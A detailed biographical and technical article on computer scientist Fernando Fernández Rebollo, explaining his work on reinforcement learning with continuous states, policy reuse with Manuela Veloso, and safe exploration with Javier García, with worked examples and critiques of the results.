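# Fernando Fernández Rebollo: career and research in reinforcement learning and planning

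## Education, university career and collaborators

Fernando Fernández Rebollo is a computer scientist and full professor at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M), where he heads the Planning and Learning Group. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, and on automated planning, in which a program works out its actions in advance. Other researchers cite him mostly for policy reuse, which uses old solutions to guide learning on a new task, and for a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning. He developed policy reuse with Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote the survey with Javier García.

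Fernández has spent nearly all of his career at UC3M. According to *Fernando Fernández*, the biography on his group's website, he received his first degree in computer science in 1999 and his doctorate in 2003, both there. The Spanish Ministry of Education gave him a pre-doctoral fellowship, and UC3M later gave him a doctoral prize. In the autumn of 2000 he was a visiting student at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. From October 2004 to December 2005 he was a postdoctoral fellow in the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon, on a fellowship from the ministry and the Fulbright programme. From July 2022 to June 2023 he visited the University of Texas at Austin. Peter Stone, a reinforcement learning researcher there, co-authored his 2024 paper on learning from recorded data.

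UC3M made Fernández a full professor (*catedrático*) of computer science and artificial intelligence in March 2024, according to *Resolución de 21 de marzo de 2024* (2024), a notice in the BOE, Spain's official gazette. He heads the Planning & Learning Group, which grew out of Scalab, an older group in the same department, in 2003, according to the group's home page. The group mainly studies automated task planning, sometimes combined with machine learning, according to UC3M's *Planning and Learning Group* page. He also co-founded Inrobics, a company that makes robots for rehabilitation therapy, and won JPMorgan research awards in 2020 and 2021.

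### Reinforcement learning and planning

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. This assumption later caused Fernández trouble. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The learner looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted at each step by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 received on the third action from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 to the return.

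Q-learning, the algorithm behind most of his early work, keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action the program observes the reward r and the new state s′, and changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α (alpha) sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Fernández and Borrajo (2008), in *Two Steps Reinforcement Learning*, used γ = 0.9 and an α that started at 0.2. With those values, if the old entry is 5, the action brings no reward, and the best entry in the new state is 10, then the target value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the new entry is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8. Over many such updates, a distant reward also changes the entries for the earlier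 steps that lead to it.

A program that always took the action with the highest entry could settle on mediocre actions early and never find better ones, so it also needs exploration, which means trying other actions. The usual method is epsilon-greedy, in which the program picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry. With ε = 0.1, it makes a random choice about once in ten actions.

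Automated planning uses an explicit model of what each action does to compute a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. For instance, the model for a delivery robot includes the rule that the robot must be in the same room as a parcel to pick it up, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that delivers the parcel.

### A table for continuous states

A Q-table needs a row for every state, but a robot's distance to a ball is a real number, so there are infinitely many states. Dividing the distances into a fine grid still leaves more states than the robot could visit often enough to learn from.

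Daniel Borrajo supervised Fernández Rebollo's doctoral thesis at UC3M, *Aprendizaje por refuerzo en espacios de estados continuos* ("Reinforcement learning in continuous state spaces"). In the acknowledgements, Fernández Rebollo recalls that Borrajo gave him a survey of reinforcement learning before he had finished his first degree. The thesis cover is dated 2002, but the university repository gives the date of the defence as 1 April 2003.

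By then the two had already published a first answer. Fernández and Borrajo (2000), in *VQQL. Applying Vector Quantization to Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a technique from signal compression. Vector quantization replaces a large set of points with a short list of representative ones, called prototypes, and treats every point as if it were the nearest prototype. VQQL (vector quantization for Q-learning) works as follows:

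1. The program acts for a while and records the states it meets.
2. It places a single prototype at the average of those states, then doubles the number of prototypes.
3. It assigns each recorded state to the nearest prototype and moves each prototype to the average of its states, until the average error almost stops falling. A prototype left with no states takes over part of a crowded region.
4. It repeats the doubling and adjusting until it has the number of prototypes that the designer asked for.
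5. It runs Q-learning on a table with one row per prototype.

Fernández and Borrajo tested VQQL on a goalkeeper in the RoboCup simulator, in which software agents play football. The goalkeeper's state consisted of the ball's distance and direction and the rate at which each was changing. An evenly spaced grid over these quantities, at a tolerable precision, required 17 × 90 × 15 × 85 = 1,950,750 states, while VQQL used 2,048. They reported an average squared error of 2.7 for the grid and less than 2.0 for VQQL's prototypes, but the four terms they added up for the grid come to about 2.07, so the gain in precision was slight. VQQL needed far fewer states because it derived them from the data, and so used no table rows for the many combinations of distance and direction that never occur in play.

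The goalkeeper could turn to one of five angles relative to the ball and dash at full power, and it received a reward only for a successful catch. On 100 test kicks aimed at the goal, a goalkeeper moving at random stopped 20%, one that always ran at the ball stopped 25%, and the best VQQL goalkeepers stopped close to 60%. With fewer than 128 states the learner did little better than chance, and with 4,096 or more its performance fell again, probably because the same experience was spread over too many states. A hundred kicks are too few to distinguish between similar numbers of states, but the gap between 25% and 60% is far too large to be due to luck.

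The thesis adds a comparison with an even grid of 4,096 states, on which the goalkeeper learned nothing useful. Fernández Rebollo also reports a success rate above 60% for VQQL at 1,024 and 2,048 states, but the thesis counts a success whenever the goalkeeper gets the ball into the small area where a catch is possible, even if it doesn't catch the ball.

VQQL's inventors point out two weaknesses in the method. The designer has to guess the number of prototypes or try several. VQQL also groups states by how close together they are, not by their value, so it can break the Markov assumption. For example, a robot might move exactly one cell per action in a square room of 5 × 5 cells. If the room is divided into 6 × 6 regions instead, the same action from some regions will sometimes reach the goal and sometimes miss it, depending on where in the region the robot started. The environment is deterministic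 but looks random to the learner, and the table cannot settle on the right values. Mavridis and Baras, engineers at the University of Maryland who cite VQQL among earlier work, make the related criticism that state-grouping schemes in general are usually fixed and ad hoc, and therefore sub-optimal.

### Two learning phases

The solution was to use the values to set the boundaries between states. The thesis contains a first version of this method, and the 2008 paper generalized it.

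The method assumes that reward comes only at the goal. In a world without randomness, an action can then have only a few values: the full reward if it reaches the goal at once, γ times the reward if one more action is needed, γ² times the reward if two more are needed, and so on. Estimating the value becomes a classification problem, for which machine learning has many existing tools. In the first phase, the program labels its recorded experience with these values, trains one classifier per action to predict the labels, uses the predictions to relabel the experience, and repeats. Each round extends the value estimates one step further from the goal.

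Errors spread outwards in the same way, and the policies from the first phase alone were poor. But the classifier also divides the space into regions whose borders lie roughly where the value changes. The second phase therefore uses these regions as the rows of a Q-table, with a separate division for each action. It starts from the first-phase values and corrects them by running ordinary Q-learning over the same experience.

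Fernández and Borrajo tested the method on a simulated robot in an office 24 cells long and 21 wide, with walls and two goal areas. The robot learned from 4,000 short trials of ten actions each and then had up to 100 actions to reach a goal in each of 4,000 test trials. Noise blurred its reading of its own position, by up to a fifth of a cell at the highest level. The percentages of successful test trials, rounded, were:

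| Method | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even grid, size found by trial | 63 | 68 | 68 | 64 |
| VQQL, size found by trial | 64 | 70 | 69 | 63 |
| First phase only, nearest-prototype classifier | 37 | 36 | 35 | 29 |
| Both phases, nearest-prototype classifier | 77 | 75 | 79 | 73 |
| Both phases, decision rules | 69 | 59 | 62 | 56 |
| Even grid matched by hand to the cells | 100 | 92 | 85 | 65 |

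The second phase roughly doubled the success rate of the first, and with the right classifier the combination beat VQQL at every noise level. With decision rules instead, it beat VQQL only when there was no noise. A designer who knew the office layout could still get better results by grouping states by hand, except at the highest noise level, but the method provides a decent grouping when nobody knows the right one.

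The method can also require a lot of computation. On the Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to balance upright, the number of prototypes grew exponentially and passed 25,000 after 18 rounds, and the program had to compare every new state with all of them.

### Teams of robots

The same line of work led to a problem with several learners. In *A Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Cooperative Multi-Robot Domains* (2005), Fernández, Borrajo and Parker worked on a task in which a team of robots has to keep as many moving targets as possible in view. Lynne Parker, a roboticist at the University of Tennessee, had defined the task. The score is the average share of targets that at least one robot can see. In the thesis version, each robot sees 1,000 units in every direction and the area has a radius of 5,000 units, so ten robots standing still could cover at most 40% of it.

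At first each robot knew only the position of the furthest target in its view, and its reward was the number of targets it could see at the end of a trial. VQQL reached 59% with just 16 states, and more states did not help because the ten robots all followed the same policy. A screenshot in the thesis shows them bunched into three groups that chased the same targets, so most of the team was redundant.

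The researchers then gave each robot the positions of the nearest target, the furthest target and the nearest other robot, and took two points off its reward if another robot was in view at the end of the trial. This penalty encouraged the robots to spread out, though nobody had programmed them to do so. VQQL rose to 65% but needed 2,048 states. The two-phase method reached 62% with fewer than 200 states, and 66.5% when each robot learned its own table in the second phase.

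Those scores are very close, and VQQL's is the best from several table sizes. The two-phase method's main advantage was that it found a small table without a search. Both methods fell short of the 71% achieved by a hand-written controller in which targets attract the robots and other robots repel them. Both also relied on people to choose what the robots could sense and what the reward should penalise. Fernández and colleagues list automating these choices as future work.

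### Main collaborators

Borrajo was first Fernández's supervisor and then his co-author for well over a decade. After the thesis, their joint papers moved towards planning. They covered how a planner can learn from the failures of its plans, how machine learning in general can help planners, and how planning can organise the steps of a data analysis. Records in Consorcio Madroño's research portal also link both men to the doctoral theses of Sergio Jiménez (2011), on planning and learning under uncertainty, and Moisés Martínez (2016), on planning with simplified models. The central classifier in the two-phase method came from Fernández's separate collaboration with Pedro Isasi.

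Javier García (Francisco Javier García Polo) was Fernández's doctoral student. *Aprendizaje por Refuerzo para la Toma de Decisiones Segura* (García Polo, 2012) deals with safe decision-making where both states and actions are continuous. It extends the problem of Fernández's thesis and adds the risk of damage while learning. The two had previously worked on simulated football and on SIMBA, a business simulator for teaching management, in which they trained programs to make a company's decisions. They have continued to publish together, mainly on safe reinforcement learning and more recently on attacks against learning systems and on trading in financial markets.

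Veloso was connected with Fernández's work before his stay at Carnegie Mellon. She co-founded the RoboCup Federation, according to the Computing Research Association's profile *Manuela Veloso*, and the goalkeeper's training routine in the 2000 paper resembled one that she and Stone had used. The main product of the postdoctoral stay was policy reuse, which she and Fernández presented in two conference papers in 2006. In 2018 they co-wrote with others a workshop paper on how robots can reschedule their tasks when something fails or an opportunity comes up.

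## Reusing learned policies on new tasks

A robot that has learned to reach one room of an office normally starts again from an empty Q-table when its goal moves to another room, even though the walls and doors have not moved. During Fernández's stay at Carnegie Mellon, he and Veloso looked for a way to use the old solution while learning the new one. This is a form of transfer learning, the use of knowledge from one task to learn another faster. Their 2006 paper, *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, presents three algorithms that build on each other.

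Fernández and his co-authors distinguish a domain from a task. A domain consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, and a task adds a reward function. For example, all the tasks in one office share a map and differ only in where the reward is. The policies learned on earlier tasks form a policy library.

Before 2006, some researchers transferred learning between tasks by copying old Q-values into the new task's table, which can mislead the learner if the tasks are very different. Others packaged old behaviour into "options", routines that run until some end condition holds. Policy reuse takes only single actions from an old policy, so nobody has to define when a routine should stop. It needs only a rule that gives an action for each state, not the old Q-values.

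### Following one old policy

The basic algorithm is an exploration strategy called π-reuse. At each step, the program follows the old policy with probability ψ and otherwise chooses an action from the new policy by the epsilon-greedy method. It multiplies ψ by a decay factor υ (upsilon) after each step and resets ψ to its initial value at the start of the next episode. Whichever policy supplied the action, the program uses the outcome to update the Q-table for the new task. Q-learning permits this because its update relies on the best action in the next state, not on the action the program actually takes there.

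Fernández and Veloso set ψ to 1 and υ to 0.95, so the first action always comes from the old policy. By step 15, ψ has fallen to 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, so the program follows the old policy 49% of the time, takes the new policy's best action 26% of the time and acts at random 25% of the time. By step 50, it takes the new policy's best action about 84% of the time. The program mostly follows the old policy early in the episode because Q-learning spreads information about the reward backwards from the goal, so the new table becomes reliable near the goal first.

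The test used the 24-by-21 office from Fernández's work with Borrajo, but this time the robot had the correct grid of cells from the start. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 100 actions and 0 otherwise. Each task lasted 2,000 episodes from random starting points, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.95. The researchers measured the gain, the discounted reward per episode averaged over all episodes so far. An episode that reaches the goal on the 31st action adds about 0.2 to the sum. Since the average includes the earliest episodes, slow learning lowers it even if the final policy is excellent.

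Without any old policy, a robot that always took the action with the highest Q-value reached a gain of almost 0.1. A version of epsilon-greedy that became less random over time did somewhat better. With π-reuse, the outcome depended on the old policy:

- A policy whose goal was in the same room as the new one lifted the gain above 0.15 within 100 episodes and to about 0.2 after 400.
- A policy for another fairly similar task brought the gain to about 0.15 after 500 episodes.
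- Policies for two very different tasks kept the gain below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch.

Fernández and Veloso turned this dependence into a measure of similarity. The reuse gain of an old policy is the gain the learner obtains on the new task with its help. Comparing the tasks directly would be harder, since two goals can be close together on the map but on opposite sides of a wall. The reuse gain also becomes informative quickly; after 25 episodes, the policy from the same room already had a clearly higher gain than the others.

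### Choosing from a library

PRQ-Learning (policy reuse in Q-learning) estimates the reuse gains while it learns. Before each episode it picks either an old policy or the new one. If it picks an old policy, it runs π-reuse for that episode, and if it picks the new one, it takes the action with the highest Q-value throughout. It then updates the average gain W of the policy it picked. The probability of picking policy j comes from a formula known as a softmax:

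P(j) = exp(τWⱼ) / Σ exp(τWₚ)

The sum runs over all the old policies and the new one. The temperature parameter τ (tau) starts at 0, making every policy equally likely, and rises by 0.05 per episode, increasingly favouring policies with high gains.

At episode 500, τ is 25. If the new policy has a gain of 0.3, one old policy has 0.15 and three others have 0.05 each, the new policy's term is exp(7.5), or about 1,808. The term for the old policy with a gain of 0.15 is exp(3.75), or about 43, and the other three are about 3.5 each. The new policy's share is 1,808 out of 1,861, or about 97%. With the same gains at episode 100, when τ is 5, its share would be 43%.

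*Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (Fernández and Veloso, 2012) gives a detailed account of a run with similar gains. The library held the policy from the same room and three policies for very different tasks. The reuse gains of those three soon settled below 0.05, while the same-room policy's gain rose to 0.15. The new policy began to improve around episode 100 and was the most likely to be chosen after about episode 400. By episode 500, its gain exceeded 0.3.

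When the library held only the three dissimilar policies, the robot learned about as well as one that had no library and always took the action with the highest Q-value. Fernández and Veloso conclude that a useless library does no harm. Their results don't quite support this, because epsilon-greedy learning from scratch ended with a higher gain than the greedy strategy they used for comparison. But PRQ-Learning did much better than following a dissimilar policy in every episode.

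### Deciding which policies to keep

A robot that stored every policy it learned would have more and more candidates to try. PLPR (policy library through policy reuse) therefore stores a new policy only if the best reuse gain in the library is less than δ (delta) times the new policy's own gain. With δ = 0.25 and a new policy with a gain of 0.3, the threshold is 0.075. PLPR would keep the new policy if the best reuse gain were 0.05, but discard it after the task if the best reuse gain were 0.15, because it could easily learn the policy again.

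Fernández and Veloso gave the robot 50 tasks in random order, each with its goal in a different place, and repeated the experiment ten times. With δ = 0.25, the library ended up with about 14 policies. The office has 15 rooms, and in the library they show, most rooms have exactly one stored policy. The program had no information about rooms, but its policies largely matched them because two goals in the same room require nearly the same route.

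The researchers describe this as learning the structure of the domain. But whether the number of stored policies matches the number of rooms depends on δ. The program stored one policy with δ = 0, almost all 50 with δ = 1, and an intermediate number with values in between. Someone who did not already know the floor plan would have no obvious reason to choose δ = 0.25.

The average gain over the 50 tasks rose above 0.2 for every δ from 0.25 upwards, compared with about 0.12 for learning from scratch. Fernández and Veloso call this an improvement of almost 100%, but going from 0.12 to 0.2 is an improvement of 67%, and doubling would require 0.24. A library containing only the first policy reached about 0.16, so much of the benefit came from having any earlier policy to reuse. Perhaps even a policy for the wrong goal moves the robot through doors that it would take a long time to find at random.

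The 2012 paper gives the decay factor in this experiment as 0.05. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.95, since the settings were supposed to be the same as before, and a factor of 0.05 would nearly eliminate the old policy after one step.

### From one football game to another

The office tasks all had the same states and actions. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Inter-Task Transfer Learning* (2010), which Fernández wrote with García and Veloso, extends the method to tasks where these differ. Its test problem was Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball away from another. Adding players changes both the state, which includes their positions, and the actions, since there are more teammates to pass to.

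The solution uses two mappings. One converts a state of the new game into a state of the old game, so that the old policy can suggest an action, and the other converts that action back. For example, a learner moving from three keepers to four might ignore the teammate furthest from the ball. π-reuse then works as before. The three researchers report that it significantly outperformed a basic learner in several versions of Keepaway. However, Fernández and Veloso had noted in their 2006 paper that such a mapping takes considerable expert knowledge.

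### A lower bound on the gain

The 2012 paper, which appeared in print in 2013, also contains a theoretical guarantee. It applies to a library that covers the whole domain: for every possible task, at least one stored policy must have a reuse gain greater than δ times the gain of an optimal policy. The library must also contain no redundant policies. According to the paper's Theorem 3, a robot that learns a new task by running PRQ-Learning with such a library obtains an average gain W that satisfies

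W > ηδW*

Here W* is the optimal gain and η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how accurately the algorithm has estimated the gains. A value of 0.95 allows errors of about 5%.

The theorem assumes that PRQ-Learning finds an optimal policy. Fernández and Veloso acknowledge that this could in theory take infinitely many episodes. Their main proof that PLPR builds a suitable library assumes that it estimates every gain perfectly, that similarity between policies is the same in both directions, and that the robot faces an infinite series of random tasks. A second version of the result allows for estimation errors and uses a different similarity threshold, but keeps the other two assumptions.

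The proof also seems to have a gap. It covers a worst case in which only the most similar old policy yields any reward. By the definition of the library, that policy's reuse gain exceeds δW*. The proof then concludes that the average gain over all episodes is at least η times this reuse gain. But η limits only the errors in the estimates, not the number of episodes in which the algorithm uses other policies. With five policies to choose from, each is used in about a fifth of the earliest episodes, so the average gain at that stage of the worst case would be only about a fifth of the best policy's, however accurate the estimates were. The inequality may well hold over a long run, as the algorithm shifts towards better policies, but proving it would require a limit on the number of episodes that use the others.

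The bound is also weak in practice. With δ = 0.25 and an optimal gain of 0.3, it guarantees at most 0.075, which is less than the robot achieved in the office with no library.

### What is policy reuse supposed to achieve?

In *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (2013), Mahmud, Hawasly and colleagues objected that Fernández and Veloso had never concretely defined the goal of policy reuse. As a result, they argued, π-reuse abandons an old policy partway through each episode even when that policy is optimal for the new task, and nothing rigorous connects the softmax to the benefit of using a policy. The objection is a little too strong, since the 2006 paper names average gain as the quantity to maximise, although it doesn't specify how much gain is enough.

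Mahmud and colleagues proposed such a standard, based on regret. They compare the algorithm's total reward with what it would have earned by using any one of the old policies, or plain Q-learning, in every episode. The shortfall must grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. This turns policy reuse into a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Their algorithm, EXP-3-Transfer, treats each old policy as one machine and Q-learning as another. For c old policies and T episodes, the average shortfall is at most

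2.63 × √((c + 1) ln(c + 1) / T)

times the range of possible returns. This is the kind of limit on wasted episodes that Theorem 3 needs, but it takes a long time to become useful. With 14 old policies it comes to 37% of the range after 2,000 episodes and 17% after 10,000.

They compared the two methods on a surveillance task in a 48-by-48 grid, where the program had to inspect the right locations in the right order to catch intruders. After 10,000 episodes on the harder version, EXP-3-Transfer had earned far more points than the Fernández–Veloso method, especially when there were 300 earlier tasks. But the task favoured a method that runs old policies unchanged. Inspecting a location next to the correct one earned 190 points instead of 200, so an old policy could be nearly optimal without further learning. EXP-3-Transfer also did better only after its designers added a rule for eliminating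 bad policies early, which weakens the original guarantee.

EXP-3-Transfer also benefited when the researchers grouped similar tasks and kept one policy per group, while the older Fernández–Veloso method got worse. They suspect that it uses old policies mainly to explore, so removing some leaves it with fewer ways to explore. They also write that the earlier work did not consider which tasks to keep, but this claim overlooks PLPR.

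Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015) use the same name for a different problem in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*. They assume there is no time to learn a new policy, so the program has to find the best existing one within a few episodes. The program first runs every stored policy on every known type of task and records the results. On a new task, it estimates the probability that the task is of each type and updates these estimates after every episode using Bayes' rule.

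Their simplest example is a robot golfer with four clubs, three shots and only a rough sense of distance. It has practised on holes of 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards and now faces one of 179 yards. Its first shot, with the longest club, goes between 20 and 50 yards too far. This result fits the 170-yard hole best, so the robot switches to the club that worked there, which is the right one. It has ruled out the two shorter clubs without trying them. PRQ-Learning can't do this, because an episode with one old policy updates only that policy's estimated gain. In a surveillance test with 68 stored policies, several versions of the Bayesian method settled on a choice after about 15 episodes. However, the method requires the advance testing, and it can never do better than the best policy in the library.

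### Comparing simulated markets

Fernández later used the reuse gain mainly as a measure of similarity. In *Similarity Metrics for Transfer Learning in Financial Markets* (2021), Pino, García and colleagues, including Fernández and Svitlana Vyetrenko of JPMorgan, asked which simulated markets most resemble a given target market. Traders could then test strategies in a realistic simulation before risking money.

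The team set up seven markets in a simulator called ABIDES. Each had 100 basic traders and one Q-learning trader that could buy, sell or do nothing. Market 1, the target, had no other traders. The rest also had "noise" traders, who trade at random, or "momentum" traders, who follow price trends, or both. The researchers compared the markets in three ways:

- They compared statistical properties of the price changes, as human experts do.
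- They trained a neural network to reproduce the experience of a trader in one market and measured its error on another.
- They computed the reuse gain of each market's policy in market 1.

The first two methods put markets 1, 5 and 6 in one group and the four markets with momentum traders in another. The reuse gain also ranked the policies from markets 5 and 6 highest, and Pino and colleagues conclude that all three methods agree.

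The reuse gain is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. All six policies earned similar rewards under π-reuse. When the researchers turned exploration off, the policy from market 7 also matched or beat ordinary Q-learning, although market 7 has momentum traders and belongs to the other group. PRQ-Learning did earn more than Q-learning throughout, and from about episode 50 it increasingly chose the policies from markets 5 and 6. In real trading, computing a reuse gain would also mean learning in the target market and taking the losses this involves, whereas the statistical comparison needs only price data.

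### Later work on policy reuse

Bossens and Sobey (2022) wrote in *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity* that no other study of lifelong reinforcement learning had matched the 50-task experiment in number of tasks. They also noted that PLPR has to learn each task properly before it can decide whether to keep the policy. If tasks change at random before learning is complete, unfinished policies accumulate, which is a serious burden when each one is a large neural network. Their alternative fixes the number of policies in advance and keeps training them as tasks recur. On 27 versions of a pole-balancing task, it needed up to five times fewer policies.

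*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policy reuse as a widely used strategy for learning a series of tasks. This category is broader than Fernández and Veloso's method and includes simply starting from an old policy and adjusting it. One method in the survey, ClonEx-SAC, is closer to theirs because it explores a new task with whichever past policy earns the highest return.

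*Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers several later methods based on π-reuse, including one that learns when to stop using an old policy. It also covers García and Fernández's use of π-reuse to take a teacher's advice. The review finds no support for a general claim that transfer helps, which is consistent with the 2006 experiment, where reusing dissimilar policies did harm.

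In *LEVER*, Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026) tested how far policy reuse can go without new experience. Their system, which builds on a separate theory of model reuse, takes a task description in ordinary language, finds relevant policies in a library and combines their Q-values. In small grid worlds, it did about as well as training from scratch when only the immediate reward counted, but its results got worse when it had to plan many steps ahead. It also cannot discover a necessary action that the stored policies never tried, whereas PRQ-Learning can, because it continues to explore and to learn a policy of its own.

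## Safe reinforcement learning with Javier García

Exploration does no harm in a simulated office, where the worst outcome is a reward of 0, but a real helicopter that tries random actions will crash. Learners are usually taught to avoid crashing with a large negative reward for each crash. However, a learner needs many crashes before its value estimates reflect the penalty, and the first would probably destroy the helicopter. Training in simulation avoids the damage, but a policy that is safe in a simulator can fail on the real machine, and some tasks have no good simulator.

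In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) proposed PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning) for such problems. It needs a teacher, an existing controller that does the task safely but not very well. The learner copies the teacher and then looks for better actions close to the copied ones. It tries to avoid error states, which end the episode with damage.

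An earlier method by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki defined a state's risk as the probability of reaching an error state from it. A learner can estimate that probability only by entering error states repeatedly. García and Fernández instead treat a state as risky if it is unlike any state in the learner's memory.

### Copying the teacher and improving on it

The memory is a list of cases. Each case contains a state s, the action to take there and an estimate V(s) of the return that follows. To judge a new state, the learner measures its distance d to the nearest stored state. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each variable. The risk is then:

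ϱ(s) = 0 if d < θ, and ϱ(s) = 1 otherwise

The threshold θ is the average distance between consecutive states when the teacher is in control, and it was 0.3 in the helicopter test. If a new state differs from the nearest stored one by 0.2 in one variable and 0.1 in another, the distance is about 0.22, so the state counts as known. If the differences are 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is about 0.36 and the state counts as unknown.

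PI-SRL works as follows:

1. The learner starts with an empty memory. In a known state it takes the action from the nearest case. In an unknown state the teacher chooses the action, and the learner stores the state and action as a new case.
2. Once it rarely needs the teacher, the learner runs its copied policy for some episodes and sets each V(s) to the average return that followed that state.
3. It then begins to explore. In a known state it takes the stored action plus a small random amount of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, with standard deviation σ (sigma). In an unknown state the teacher takes over until the learner is back in a known one.
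4. After each episode, the learner compares the total reward with the best so far. If the total is more than 5% worse, it learns nothing from that episode.
5. Otherwise it calculates δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) for each known state it visited. If δ is positive, the noisy action did better than expected and replaces the stored one. The learner also adds the unknown states to its memory as new cases.
6. If the memory grows too large, the learner deletes the cases it uses least.

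In the first stage of PI-SRL, the learner flies the helicopter from the start and the teacher helps when needed, so the memory comes to include the states that the learner's own errors lead to. García and Fernández also tried the simpler method of just recording the teacher. After 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases, the copy still crashed continuously. Its actions were always slightly off, the errors accumulated, and the helicopter drifted into states that the recording did not cover.

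The risk function measures only how unfamiliar a state is. An unknown state may be harmless, and a noisy action in a known state may still lead to a crash. García and Fernández suggest checking for known states that can lead directly to error states, but leave this to future work.

### Crashes, bankruptcies and rewards

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks. In one of them, a helicopter had to hover at a fixed point in varying wind for 6,000 steps. The task had 12 state variables and four action variables. The helicopter counted as crashed if it drifted more than 20 metres away, tilted more than 30 degrees from the target orientation, or moved or rotated too fast. The reward was negative and fell as the helicopter moved away from the target.

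They compared PI-SRL with an adapted version of Geibel and Wysotzki's method and with an evolutionary method that had won the helicopter event at a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. Dividing their totals by the number of episodes gives these averages:

| Controller | Reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −78,000 | None |
| Copy of the teacher | −85,100 | None |
| PI-SRL, medium noise | −36,000 | None |
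| PI-SRL, high noise | −15,100 | Few |
| Evolutionary method | −14,300 | Significantly more than PI-SRL |

The figures for the last three cover 5,000 episodes of learning and are averages of ten runs. García and Fernández call PI-SRL's performance with medium noise "quite weak", but at that setting it cut the teacher's losses by more than half without crashing. Geibel and Wysotzki's method needed about 3,000 episodes to learn which states were risky, and it crashed more often than PI-SRL at every setting.

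Another test used SIMBA, the business simulator. In each of 52 rounds the learner set ten quantities, such as the selling price and the advertising budget, while five hand-written programs ran competing companies. A company went bankrupt if its losses exceeded 10% of its net assets. The teacher made an average profit of €5.24 million per game and its copy made €4.02 million. PI-SRL had no bankruptcies with low or medium noise. With high noise it had a few, but it earned the highest total reward of any method, 6,693.58 over 100 games. Geibel and Wysotzki's method had too few bankruptcies to learn its risk function.

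The higher noise can cause many collisions, as a car-parking test showed. Over 500 attempts, PI-SRL with high noise earned a total reward of 3,053, compared with about 2,375 for the teacher. It discovered a shorter route on the other side of an obstacle, but it also hit something an average of 78.8 times, or on roughly one attempt in six. The car's shorter route passed close to the obstacle, whereas the helicopter had fewer accidents because the states in its memory were far from the crash limits from the beginning.

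When the researchers tripled the random error in the steering after the copying stage, the car collided repeatedly even without added noise (σ = 0).

Choosing σ is also a problem. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good or the damage is high, but with a real helicopter, that much damage could mean losing the aircraft.

### Asking for help earlier

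In a later paper, the two researchers criticised their own risk function. With a threshold, the learner calls the teacher only once it is already in unknown territory. By then the helicopter may be about to crash, and no advice can save it. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the risk rise gradually with distance. Their algorithm, PR-SRL (policy reuse for safe reinforcement learning), uses the risk as the probability of following the teacher:

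ϱ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(1 − d/θ) − 1))

This simplified form matches their description, in which the curve shifts towards shorter distances for extra caution. The minus sign in the printed formula would shift it the other way, but it is probably a mistake, because the shift made the learner more cautious in their experiments.

The parameter k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 6 and θ = 0.3, the learner follows the teacher 12% of the time at a distance of 0.15, 50% at 0.25 and 73% at 0.3. With k = 1, it follows the teacher half the time even in a state identical to a stored one, which leaves less room for improvement. As k increases, the curve approaches the earlier all-or-nothing rule.

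PR-SRL combines this function with π-reuse, the exploration strategy from Fernández's work with Veloso. The teacher replaces the old policy, and the risk replaces the probability ψ. While ψ falls with every step of an episode in the original method, the risk depends on the learner's current state, so the teacher can take over again at any time. PR-SRL also skips the separate copying stage. Its memory starts empty, so the teacher makes all the decisions at first and fewer as the memory fills.

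García and Fernández tested four values of k on the helicopter, with ten runs of 5,000 episodes for each. The helicopter never crashed with k = 1, 3 or 6, but sometimes did with k = 12. With k = 6, the total reward was similar to that of PI-SRL, despite the extra safety. The helicopter also crashed when PR-SRL ran without the shift in the curve. With k = 12, the shift reduced the number of steps per episode on which the learner acted alone in an unknown state from 122 to 47. It also raised the number on which the learner followed the teacher in a known state from 483 to 739.

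The results in SIMBA followed the same pattern, with no bankruptcies at k = 1, 3 or 6. But each setting had only ten runs of 100 games. If the games were independent, zero bankruptcies in 1,000 games would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The helicopter result is much stronger because it had 50,000 episodes per setting.

Neither result shows that someone could set up PR-SRL on a new machine without an accident. García and Fernández fixed σ at the value that had worked best for PI-SRL in earlier runs, which included crashes and bankruptcies. For a new task, they recommend starting with small values of σ and k, raising k first, and stopping as soon as the policy is good enough. This approach is more cautious than the 2012 procedure, but they did not test the whole search.

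The method also relies on several assumptions:

- Similar actions in similar states must have similar effects, and nearby states must have similar best actions. Neither need hold near a cliff edge, for example.
- Euclidean distance must be a sensible measure of similarity. It adds differences in metres to differences in metres per second, so the result depends on the units.
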